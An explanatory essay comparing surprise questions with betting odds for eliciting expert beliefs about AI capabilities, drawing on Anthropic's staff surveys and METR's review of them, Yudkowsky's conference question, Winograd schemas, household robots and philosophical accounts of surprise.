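# Asking AI experts what would surprise them, compared with asking them to bet

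## Credences about AI capabilities and why a number is needed

Expert elicitation is the practice of collecting specialists' beliefs in a form that other people can use. People turn to it when records and measurements do not settle a question, such as what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do in the future. Engineers can test what an AI model does today, but whether next year's models will run a month-long project by themselves is a matter of judgement. People who have to plan around the answer usually ask those who build or study the models.

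Asking AI experts what would surprise them gets an answer in ordinary words, while asking what odds they would accept in a bet gets a number. Whether the words can replace the number depends on how someone plans to use the answer.

### Terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. An engineer who gives one chance in five to the claim that a certain model can repair a bank's payment software unaided has a credence of 0.2, or 20%. Nobody can observe a credence directly, so someone has to elicit it. Elicitation covers any procedure for getting beliefs out of people in a usable form: a questionnaire sent to a thousand AI researchers is one, and so is an hour's interview with one of them. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, named interviews and surveys as the most common forms. (AI developers also speak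 of "eliciting" a model's abilities, by which they mean coaxing the best performance out of it. That is a different activity.)

A credence in a vague claim is not very informative. Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether a forecast or bet came true. For "AI can do a programmer's job", they would have to specify which job, how well, at what cost and who judges. The wording can change the forecast a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, compared two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires that businesses put the machines to work. The two events sound much alike, but their median dates are 69 years apart.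 Changes of framing within a single definition can also move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A researcher who gives 20% to each of fifty claims about forthcoming models is well calibrated at that level if about ten of them come true. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are already known, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of such forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

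A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases. If AI models had reached near-perfect scores on 12 of the last 20 test suites within two years of each suite's release, the base rate for the next suite would be 60%. An expert can start from that figure and adjust it. For a capability that no model has yet shown, though, it is often unclear which past cases are comparable.

### One claim, two questions

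Consider the claim that an AI model will complete a four-week software project with no human help by 31 December 2027. Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which observable events would make them revisit their plans, and one of their examples is AI systems finishing multiweek software projects on their own. Suppose the claim also has resolution criteria: the project comes from a list that a panel drew up beforehand, an experienced engineer would need four weeks to complete it, and the result has to pass tests that the model has not seen.

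An expert asked "Would you be surprised if this happened?" might answer "Yes, I would" or "Not really", perhaps with a reason. If the interviewer instead asks "What odds would you need before you put money on it?", the expert might answer "4 to 1", meaning they would stake $1 to win $4. Odds of 4 to 1 against the event correspond to a probability of 20%, because at that probability someone who made many such bets would break even, winning $4 one time in five and losing $1 the other four times.

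An expert could consistently answer both "4 to 1 against" and "Yes, I would be surprised" about the same event, but the first answer gives a listener more information. It implies a credence of 20%, though the prospect of betting may have affected the answer. The second implies only that the expert does not think the event likely, which rules out a credence of 90% but not 20%, 10% or 1%. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the event fits the expert's picture of AI.

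### A decision with a threshold

It will not do for most purchases. Suppose a company can buy a precaution for $1 million. If the capability appears by the date, the precaution prevents a loss of $20 million; if it does not appear, the company has spent the money for nothing. Write *p* for the probability that the capability appears. The precaution then saves *p* × $20 million on average, and it pays when

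*p* × $20 million > $1 million, that is, when *p* > 1/20, or 5%.

The probability above which a precaution is worth its cost depends only on the ratio of that cost to the loss it would prevent. Against the same $20 million loss, a $50,000 precaution would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.25%, and a $10 million one only above 50%.

The company asks an expert, who says "I would be surprised." People can say that about an event they consider 2% likely or one they consider 15% likely. At 2%, the precaution saves $400,000 on average, which is $600,000 less than it costs. At 15%, it saves $3 million on average, which is $2 million more than it costs. The company can't tell from this answer whether the expert's probability is above or below 5%.

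The example assumes that the precaution always works and that the company cares only about average costs. If the precaution worked half the time, the threshold would double to 10%. A company that would go bankrupt from a $20 million loss might sensibly buy the precaution even if the probability were below 5%. These details change the threshold, but the company still has to compare a probability with it.

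Sarma and colleagues give advice that sounds close to the opposite. They want planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimise around them as point estimates, and they note that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without waiting to agree on how likely one is. They also point out that an official who hears "20%" learns little about whether a particular policy would change that figure. They are surely right about this, but the remedy they propose, conditional forecasts (how likely is the event if we do this, and how likely if we do not?), requires more numbers.

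The Taiwan case fits the arithmetic as well. When the loss is much larger than the cost of preparing for it, the threshold is so low that almost any probability a serious person would entertain is above it, so planners don't need to settle the exact figure. They may not need one when the threshold is high either. If the precaution is worth taking only above 50%, "I would be surprised" is probably all the company needs, since few people are surprised by what they think is more likely than not. A number is useful for thresholds in between, where reasonable estimates fall on both sides, or when a budget covers only some precautions.

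### Who asks, and for what

Academic and non-profit researchers have done much of the asking. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted twelve major surveys between 2006 and 2020, some of experts and some of the public. They thought such work could help governments and large organisations make better decisions, and help researchers in AI safety and governance choose better projects. Governments want forecasts for contingency planning. Sarma and colleagues address their advice on using forecasts mainly to US executive agencies, Congress and the national security community.

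AI developers have a narrower reason to ask. Some have written policies with capability thresholds, beyond which a model calls for stronger safeguards, and before a release somebody has to decide whether the new model has crossed one. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide this for its model Claude Opus 4.6. A model would cross one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of its staff, which it described in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing.

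Sixteen members of the technical staff judged whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming "a drop-in replacement for an entry-level (L4) researcher" within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that feeds it instructions and lets it act). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some, for instance, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

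The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic based on this survey and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the responses had been miscounted. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count after the follow-up was fifteen people below 50% and one without an answer. METR also thought that Anthropic could have biased the result by following up only with people whose answers implied more risk, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

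The more serious objection is that the answer options were too coarse. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Unlike a question about surprise, this one at least had a stated cut-off. But eleven people who tick that box may all have a credence of 1%, or all have one of 45%, and Anthropic was using the answers to support the claim that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

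A finer scale would not have fixed every problem with the survey. METR's earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people are calibrated about what AI does to their own work. The survey's framing may also have been a problem. Staff read at the start that their answers were one of the main inputs on the threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on other grounds, mainly its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had automated a risky field of research with it.

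### Present models and future models

In April 2026, Anthropic asked staff much the same question about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that one of the 18 participants thought the model could already stand in for a junior research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that both figures would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had the last time, but it didn't hold those discussions.

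The lone respondent was making a claim about what a model can do now, so there is already a right answer, and more testing can bring people closer to it. The answer can still be hard to find because a model's performance depends on how people set it up. On a task of speeding up low-level code, Anthropic's best result with Opus 4.6 was a 190-fold speedup using its standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup using an experimental one. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might succeed with a different setup. The four who gave a 50% chance also had to judge the effect of setup, since they were estimating how much more an existing model would do after three months of other people's engineering.

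METR ran into the same limit in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. In a passage included in Anthropic's system card, METR judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks. That judgement is careful, but without a number, a reader could take it to mean that the model has a 5% or a 35% chance of being able to do the work.

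Uncertainty about future models is different because they can't be tested yet. Their capabilities will depend on how much money and computing power developers have, and on ideas that nobody has had yet. One person can reasonably hold very different credences about current and future models. For example, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the researcher threshold, but in the same passage expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross it.

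A bet on that expectation would have needed resolution criteria, because the threshold soon changed. By June the test was whether models could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI progress had sped up dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic no longer relied on a staff survey to decide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, bases its conclusion about substitution mainly on daily use inside the company, where the model did "not seem close" to replacing researchers. Anthropic also gave one figure that a bet could use. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose faults that the company's engineers have already solved.

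Either question works for either kind of uncertainty. For an existing model, one can ask experts whether they would be surprised to learn that it can already do a task, or ask for odds that it will pass a trial starting on Monday. For future models, one can ask whether success by the end of 2027 would surprise them, or ask for odds on it. A bet on the Monday trial could be settled within weeks, while a bet on 2027 may not be settled until the last day of that year.

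## What a surprise question asks

An expert can answer "Would you be surprised if an AI model completed a four-week software project by the end of 2027?" with one word. To learn more, an interviewer can ask how surprised the expert would be, what would surprise them, or what is the easiest task they are confident AI will not be able to do by then. All of these are surprise questions, but some get much more information than others.

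### Four ways to ask

The answer to a yes-or-no surprise question depends on the respondent's unstated surprise threshold, the probability at which they stop saying that an outcome would surprise them. If surprise follows probability, which it does only roughly, "yes, I would be surprised" means that the expert's credence is below their threshold, and "no" means that it is at or above it. Doctors use this form too, when they ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the year.

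The graded form ("How surprised, from 0 to 10?") ranks events by how much they would surprise the expert. An expert who answers 3 for a one-week project and 8 for a four-week one presumably thinks the longer project is less likely, and the interviewer learns this without asking for a probability. The scores are hard to use for much else. An expert could not explain in what sense an 8 is twice a 4, and one person's 8 may be another's 5, so it is unclear what an average over twenty experts would mean.

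In the open form, "What would surprise you?", the expert chooses the event. This helps when the interviewer knows too little to pick a good one. The answer can concern slow progress as well as fast. For example, an expert might be surprised if a certain test were still unsolved in 2028. But if an expert leaves an event out, they may not have thought of it.

The least-impressive-feat question is the most demanding. The expert must name the easiest task they are confident AI will not do by a given date. An expert who answers "a four-week software project" rules that out and, by implication, declines to rule out anything easier, such as a three-week project. A single answer therefore marks a boundary, but the boundary is only as reliable as the expert's ranking of tasks by difficulty, and the tasks that are hard for machines often differ from those that are hard for people.

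### Before and after the event

Experts who say before an event what would surprise them are predicting their own reaction, and the prediction is on record. If they are asked afterward whether they were surprised, they already know the outcome and have to reconstruct what they used to think. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, distorts that reconstruction. Once people know which early signs mattered, they remember those signs and forget the ones that pointed to other outcomes, so they usually report less surprise than they would have predicted.

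People who admit to being surprised may still not give a clear record of what they had expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of 15 household tasks for humanoid robots, graded from bronze to gold. Within months a robot from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said this was much faster than he had expected. He recalled allowing a month or two for some of the bronze tasks, another six months for silver and gold, and a year to a year and a half for the hardest. The magazine's introduction says he expected years to go by. Only a forecast written down in September could settle which account is closer to what he expected at the time.

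Holson's surprise was still informative, because he could say which of his assumptions was wrong. He had thought that a robot would need to sense force to turn a key in a lock or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did these tasks with cameras and no force sensors, after training on demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

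### A question at a conference

Probably the best-known least-impressive-feat question about AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described it in a 2017 essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across nearly the whole range of mental work. Yudkowsky argued that there will be no "fire alarm" for AGI, meaning no event after which everybody agrees that it is close and nobody looks foolish for acting. Some people wanted to put off work on AI safety because AGI seemed far away, but he doubted that anyone could know that it was.

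Yudkowsky attended a conference where most members of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. During audience questions, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were "very confident" AI would not manage within two years.

At first nobody spoke. Then two panellists each named a feat, sounding less sure than the panel had been about AGI. One named a robot putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, a kind of pronoun puzzle on which AI systems had recently scored 50 to 60%. That panellist felt "quite confident" that scores would not reach 80 or 90% within two years, whatever techniques people used.

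Yudkowsky thought the silence mattered more than the answers. He believed that the panellists had until then been saying what was respectable to say about hype, and were only now starting to consider what their own picture of how the field progresses ruled out. He credited most of them with realising, once asked, how hard it is to say what two years of research could not achieve.

### What became of the two answers

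A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hector Levesque proposed such pairs in 2010 as a test of machine understanding, because choosing correctly seemed to take common sense. Random guessing scores 50%, and human readers should score close to 100%. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance.

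Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the panellist had one year left, so the deadline fell in late 2018 or soon after. He also thought the panellist might be getting nervous, because a paper from within weeks of the conference had reported scores of up to 70%. Those scores were probably on a different or smaller set of puzzles, because *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original 285 sentences to 2018, at only 57.1%.

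Then scores rose quickly. Vid Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019. In June another team reported 89.0% on WNLI, a related set of problems. In November a third team reached 90.1% on 273 of the original sentences, using the language model RoBERTa, further trained on puzzles of this sort. The panellist had been right, though probably by less than a year, and would have been wrong with a three-year deadline. Yudkowsky also said the margin was narrow ("very barely so") in a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

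By then a high score no longer meant what people had hoped. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that a system can solve Winograd schemas without common-sense reasoning. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email to one of them, saying that engineers would find clever tricks for one narrow puzzle without making progress on understanding. Yudkowsky's essay makes a more general point. People are unsure how much thought a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Anyone answering his question has to pick the most modest task they think is out of reach, and they may well have overestimated its difficulty.

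The dishwasher answer has lasted much longer. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, explains that dishes are awkward to handle because they come in cluttered stacks, some are slippery or fragile, and racks leave only centimetres of room for error. According to Ngo (2026), *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, the company released a video on 27 January 2026 of a robot emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away in cabinets, then reloading the machine and starting it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the robot performed 61 actions in four minutes without human intervention.

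The panellist's condition was that nothing should break, but the dishes in the video were plastic, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out. The article added that Figure had not given an error rate or said how many attempts the video took. It was also unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen.

Other robots are at a similar stage. In June, Shen and Du (2026), in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, described the SeeLight S1 robot loading a dishwasher in a model apartment in Wuhan, with a first batch of 100 robots in household testing. 1X has given its home robot NEO hands that can sense touch and control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged in July that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. CBS News'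 *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that Tau Robotics rents out humanoid cleaners in San Francisco for $30 an hour. But operators at Tau's headquarters steer the robots remotely, and the company keeps the footage to train future models, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026).

The panellist didn't describe the feat precisely enough to settle whether it has happened yet. Figure's robot did it in January 2026, if one good run with plastic dishes is enough. But there is no good evidence that any robot can do it day after day in ordinary kitchens, with glasses. In The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University suggests more useful tests for household robots, such as whether a robot can deal with an unfamiliar object and how long it can work before someone has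 to step in. A bet on the dishwasher would have had to include terms like these.

Both predictions came true, one by a margin of months and the other, at least for humanoid robots, by about seven years. Nobody listening to the panel could have told from the wording which prediction was safer. If the two panellists had quoted odds, the difference might have shown, but they might also have quoted the same odds.

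### What the silence can support

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps. ("Model" here means an expert's picture of how the field progresses, not an AI model.)

1. The panellists were confident that AGI was at least ten years away.
2. If that confidence came from a model of progress in AI, the model must rule out some things over the next ten years.
3. It is easier to rule things out over two years than over ten. The same model should therefore rule out much weaker feats over two years, and the expert should have examples ready.
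4. When he asked for one, the panel hesitated.
5. So their confidence about AGI did not come from such a model.

Step 3 may not hold. Suppose an expert thinks that AGI requires ten separate breakthroughs, that each will take at least a year, and that the field can only make them one at a time, in an order nobody can predict. AGI is then at least ten years away, but any particular breakthrough might be among the first two. If each takes exactly a year and every order is equally likely, each breakthrough has a 20% chance of arriving within two years. The expert has good reason to think AGI is at least ten years away, but can't honestly claim to be very confident that any particular breakthrough won't happen within two.

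The example is artificial, and Yudkowsky has a decent reply to it. An expert who held this view could have answered "any three of these ten", since the model rules that out. Yudkowsky also argued in the essay that nobody could know AGI is decades away without knowing which pieces are missing and how hard each is to get, and he doubted that anyone knew this. Still, the example shows that step 3 also has to assume that the expert knows roughly which feats will come first.

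Caution is another possible explanation for the hesitation in step 4. A wrong claim about the next two years could embarrass a panellist in front of colleagues, whereas few people will check a claim that AGI is decades away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky remarked that if anyone named too easy a feat, Hassabis would have DeepMind do it. Someone with an excellent model of AI progress might keep quiet under those conditions. But this explanation also suggests that the panellists had risked nothing by expressing their earlier confidence, which was part of Yudkowsky's complaint.

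Uncertainty is a weaker defence of the panel. If the panelists hesitated because nobody can predict two years of research, they were right to hesitate. But ten years of research should be even harder to predict, unless something like the ten-breakthrough picture is true.

Inventing an example on the spot is also difficult. The feat has to be modest enough to be interesting but hard enough that the prediction is unlikely to be proved wrong, and finding one means searching through a great many tasks. Even specialists can be slow to produce examples on request. Kocijan and colleagues report that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the standard collection of Winograd schemas, could reliably produce only three an hour. It is therefore not very strange that people who had come to discuss something else were silent for a few moments.

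The only evidence here is Yudkowsky's memory of one session where he asked the question. A better test would be easy to run, by sending experts the question a week ahead and letting them answer in private. If most of them returned good lists, the panel's silence probably came from caution or lack of time. If they returned nothing, Yudkowsky's reading would be much stronger. For now, the silence is weak evidence about where the panel's confidence came from. Surveys support his conclusion better, because Sarma and colleagues noted that a change of framing alone can move researchers' estimates by ten to fifteen years, which is more than answers based on a settled model should move.

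### The case for asking about surprise

One question from the audience turned a general discussion into two claims that people could later check, whatever the silence meant, and it took only a minute's effort. Anthropic's staff survey took far more work, and METR still found the answer options too coarse.

Surprise questions also make people imagine a particular event. An expert can say "AGI is decades away" without picturing anything, but to say whether a robot could put the dishes away, they have to picture it in a kitchen, and will probably think of wet plates, wine glasses and unfamiliar cupboards. Those details are often more useful than the yes or no, because they are the expert's reasons, and someone else can check them. If someone had asked Holson beforehand why a robot would struggle with a key, he could have mentioned force sensing, and a colleague who knew what cameras could do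 might have corrected him.

Respondents also do not have to be comfortable with probabilities. Many people who know a subject well dislike putting percentages on it, because they have never practised or because they think the precision is false. If pressed for a figure, they may refuse, or say 50% to end the conversation. Most of them can still say whether an event would surprise them, and they may be more candid about that than about an official estimate. For example, a manager who has reported that a project is on schedule may admit over lunch that a delay would not surprise her.

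The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, uses this in a planning exercise called Murphyjitsu. The planner imagines that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed, and asks, "Would I be surprised?" If not, they name the most likely cause, change the plan to deal with it, and ask again. They stop when failure would really surprise them. The psychologist Gary Klein's "premortem" is similar, except that he has a team assume the plan has failed and explain why.

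Suppose a company wants outside experts to finish testing a new AI model before its release on 1 June. The project manager asks herself whether she would be surprised if they hadn't finished by then. She wouldn't be, because the testers always get access late. She arranges access for April and asks herself again. She still wouldn't be surprised, because only one engineer knows how to run the test software, and he has booked a holiday in May. She has him train a colleague. The third time she asks, a delay would surprise her, so she stops. She may have overlooked something, since she can only find failures she can imagine. But she has fixed two problems without having to decide whether "surprised" means 5% or 15%.

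## How surprise and probability come apart

A company choosing whether to pay for a $1 million precaution has to decide whether "surprised" means 5% or 15%, which the project manager never had to do. If surprise were just the feeling that goes with a low probability, the company might be able to measure the feeling and convert it into a probability. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has a formula that seems suited to this conversion.

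### Surprisal

The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that someone gave it beforehand. With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

An event with a 50% probability carries 1 bit of surprisal when it happens. A 10% event carries about 3.3 bits, and a 1% event about 6.6. The surprisals of independent events add up, so two heads in a row from a fair coin carry 2 bits.

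The formula can also convert surprisal back into a probability, so 3.3 bits corresponds to about 10%. But people do not feel surprise in bits. An expert could report 3.3 bits only by calculating it from a credence of 10%, so the interviewer might as well have asked for the credence.

*Surprise* (Mellers, Fincher and colleagues, 2013) describes gambling studies that treated the surprise of an outcome as one minus its probability. On that measure, a 1% event is a tenth more surprising than a 10% event (0.99 against 0.90), but its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, is twice as large. To convert an expert's feeling of surprise into a probability, someone would first have to know which formula the feeling follows, if it follows either.

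### Improbable events that surprise nobody

If you toss a fair coin 20 times, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely sequences of heads and tails. Each has a probability of about one in a million and carries 20 bits of surprisal. Nearly all of them look like random jumbles and would surprise nobody. Twenty heads in a row would astonish people, although it is just as likely as any other sequence.

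Lotteries work the same way. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman discuss the Robinsons, a Tennessee couple who won $533 million at odds of 292 million to one. If somebody was bound to win, a stranger has no reason to be surprised that it was the Robinsons. The philosopher Adam Morton gives another example in *surprise* (2014). If one in a thousand old light bulbs burns out in any given month, it is hardly surprising when the old bulb in the bathroom does. But it is surprising when a new bulb flashes once and dies, even if that is more probable than the old bulb burning out.

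Things can also be surprising without being improbable. Baras and Na'aman give the example that 1/89 equals 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 and so on, where the digits 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 begin the Fibonacci sequence. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, yet this one can surprise people.

Suppose a developer reports that a new model scored exactly 61.3% on a benchmark. An expert had expected a score between 50% and 70%, and thought each of the 200 scores from 50.0% to 69.9% was equally likely. She therefore gave 61.3% a probability of 0.5%, which is 7.6 bits of surprisal, more than for a 1% event. Yet the result probably won't surprise her. If she counted any exact score with a probability below 5% as surprising, every possible result would have to surprise her.

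### Attempts at a repair

Several writers have tried to keep the link with probability by adding a further condition. The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in 1948 that an event is surprising when it is improbable compared with the alternatives. His surprise index divides the average probability one should expect the outcome to have by the probability of what actually happened:

surprise index = (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²) / *p*(actual outcome)

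For the expert with 200 equally likely scores, the numerator is 200 × (1/200)², or 1/200, and so is the denominator. The index is therefore 1, meaning no surprise. A colleague might instead have been 99% sure that the model would score 0.0%, because no earlier model had solved a single problem, and have spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other 1,000 possible scores. The colleague's index is about 98,000. So far, the index behaves as we would want.

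The coin is harder because all the sequences are equally likely, so 20 heads in a row also has an index of 1. To get a better answer, one has to group the sequences by their number of heads, which is sensible but isn't part of Weaver's formula. Then 20 heads has an index of about 131,000 and ten heads has an index of 0.7.

Paul Horwich, a philosopher of science, added a condition about the observer's other beliefs. In a passage quoted in *Probability and Surprising Events* (2014), he requires that the event *E* be improbable because of some circumstances *C* that we believe in, and that learning of *E* make those circumstances much less credible:

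*P*(*C* given *E*) ≪ *P*(*C*)

In the coin example, *C* is the belief that the coin is fair. Suppose an observer starts out 99.99% sure of this and sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that the coin has two heads. A two-headed coin is certain to give 20 heads in 20 tosses, while a fair one does so about once in a million tries. By Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating probabilities on evidence), an observer who sees 20 heads should then be only about 1% sure that the coin is fair. After a jumble of heads and tails, the observer should be 100% sure, because a two-headed coin can't land tails.

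The score of 61.3% doesn't undermine the expert's beliefs in this way, because it fits everything she believed about the model and the test. But if a rival company had reported exactly 61.3% on the same benchmark a week earlier, with the same wrong answers, she might doubt that the two companies had built their models independently. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar view from psychology, that surprising observations undermine the observer's existing model and suggest that something else caused them.

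Horwich's condition also helps explain why Benjie Holson's surprise at the household robots was worth hearing about. His *C* was the belief that a robot has to sense force to turn a key. But a listener who learns that a belief was overturned still doesn't know whether the event had seemed 5% likely or one in a million.

Baras and Na'aman also mention George Schlesinger's proposal that a surprising event must belong to an improbable kind, besides being improbable itself. The expert gave a 25% chance to a score between 60.0% and 64.9%, so 61.3% belongs to a kind she thought fairly likely. But it also belongs to the kind "within a tenth of a point of 61.3%", to which she gave only 1.5%. Someone has to decide which kinds count, and Weaver's proposal has much the same difficulty.

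David Harker held that surprises are contrary to expectations. The expert had no particular score in mind, so in one sense 61.3% was not contrary to her expectations. But she was 99.5% sure that the score would not be 61.3%. For Harker's proposal to work here, expecting an outcome has to mean more than giving it a high probability, and in that case nobody can infer her expectations from her probabilities.

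### Surprise and what matters to people

Baras and Na'aman object that these repairs consider only epistemic factors (probabilities, beliefs and expectations). They argue that surprise is fitting when a person rightly did not expect an event and it is significant to them. The Robinsons' win greatly surprises their friends but not a stranger, even though the odds are the same for both. An event can also be significant because it has moral consequences, overturns an important belief, or forms a striking pattern, such as a run of heads.

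The benchmark score can meet this condition without becoming more or less probable. If the expert's office had held a sweepstake on the result, a score of 61.3% would have surprised the colleague who had drawn that number and probably nobody else. If the developer had published the score on 13 June, which Americans write 6/13, a few people might have been mildly surprised that the date matched the score's digits.

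One could object that the winner of the sweepstake is happier than the others, not more surprised. Baras and Na'aman reply that surprise is an emotion, and that it would be odd to feel it as strongly about winning $1 as about winning $1 million at the same odds. An interviewer doesn't have to settle this, because an expert's answer may reflect both happiness and surprise.

Baras and Na'aman's account concerns when surprise is justified, but there is some evidence that people's reported surprise follows a similar pattern. Mellers and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had an even chance of receiving a mug. On a 7-point scale of surprise, they rated getting one at 5.1 and not getting one at 3.0, perhaps because volunteers in experiments seldom go home with mugs. Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl (2017), in their research review *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise*,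 favour this sort of explanation for such findings, arguing that people import expectations from everyday life and don't quite believe the odds they hear. If so, the ratings may still follow participants' credence, even though that credence differs from the stated odds. If Baras and Na'aman are right, a researcher could report more surprise at a new model that made their life's work obsolete than an indifferent colleague with the same credence would.

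### Surprise with its own rules

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle took a more radical course and gave surprise rules of its own. His potential surprise measures how hard an outcome is to believe, from zero for something perfectly possible up to a maximum for something impossible. Writing *y* for the degree of potential surprise, the main rules are:

- *y*(*A* or *B*) = the smaller of *y*(*A*) and *y*(*B*).
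- At least one of *y*(*A*) and *y*(not-*A*) is zero.
- If *A* and *B* are independent, *y*(*A* and *B*) = the larger of *y*(*A*) and *y*(*B*).

Suppose an expert would be surprised to degree 2 if an American company's model were the first to finish a four-week software project by the end of 2027, and to degree 5 if a European company's model were. She would then be surprised to degree 2 if either happened, because the less surprising outcome sets the degree. Probabilities are added instead, so if she gave the two outcomes 6% and 1%, she would give 7% to either happening.

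The second rule allows an outcome and its negation both to have zero surprise. An expert with no idea whether AI will finish such a project by then can give zero to both success and failure. Probabilities must sum to one, so if asked for those instead, she would have to say 50% or some other figure she may not believe.

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built a similar system, called ranking theory, as an account of belief. Each proposition gets a rank, usually a whole number, that measures disbelief. A rank of zero means that the person does not disbelieve it. Writing κ for the rank:

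- κ(*A* or *B*) = the smaller of κ(*A*) and κ(*B*), and at least one of κ(*A*) and κ(not-*A*) is zero.
- κ(*B* given *A*) = κ(*A* and *B*) − κ(*A*).

A person believes *A* when not-*A* has a rank above zero, and has no opinion on *A* when both have rank zero. The second line gives a rule for revising ranks on learning *A*, which makes the theory more useful than an ordering of outcomes alone.

Both systems imply that if two independent events are each unsurprising, it is unsurprising for both to happen. By repetition, the same holds for any number of independent events. This consequence is awkward, but the philosopher Martin Smith embraces it. In Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, a coin lands heads 92 times in a row. Smith argues that if the coin is known to be fair, the whole run should not surprise anyone, because no single head is surprising. Baras and Na'aman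 reject the principle. Each toss is as likely to land heads as tails, but only one of the 2⁹² possible sequences is all heads.

### Why degrees of surprise give no expected value

An expected value is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Degrees of surprise can't be used as those weights. Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent no loss if AI can finish only short software projects by the end of 2027, a $2 million loss if it can finish medium ones, and a $20 million loss if it can finish long ones. The two experts below report the same degrees of surprise.

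| Longest project AI can finish | Surprise, both experts | Net gain from precaution | Credence, expert 1 | Credence, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under two weeks | 0 | −$1 million | 80% | 50% |
| Two to four weeks | 0 | +$1 million | 19% | 40% |
| Four weeks or more | 2 | +$19 million | 1% | 10% |
| Expected net gain | cannot be calculated | | −$0.42 million | +$1.8 million |

The precaution is well worth its price given expert 2's credences, but not given expert 1's. Both sets of credences are compatible with the column of surprise degrees. Weighting the payoffs by those degrees (0, 0 and 2) would count only the outcome that both experts find hardest to believe.

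One can relate Spohn's ranks to probability by treating each step in rank as multiplying the probability by some small factor. Rank 2 then means roughly 1% if the factor is 0.1, and roughly 9% if it is 0.3. But the ranks don't fix the factor, so the company would have to get it from somewhere else. It would need the factor to turn a surprise answer into a probability, just as it would need the odds to infer a probability from a bet.

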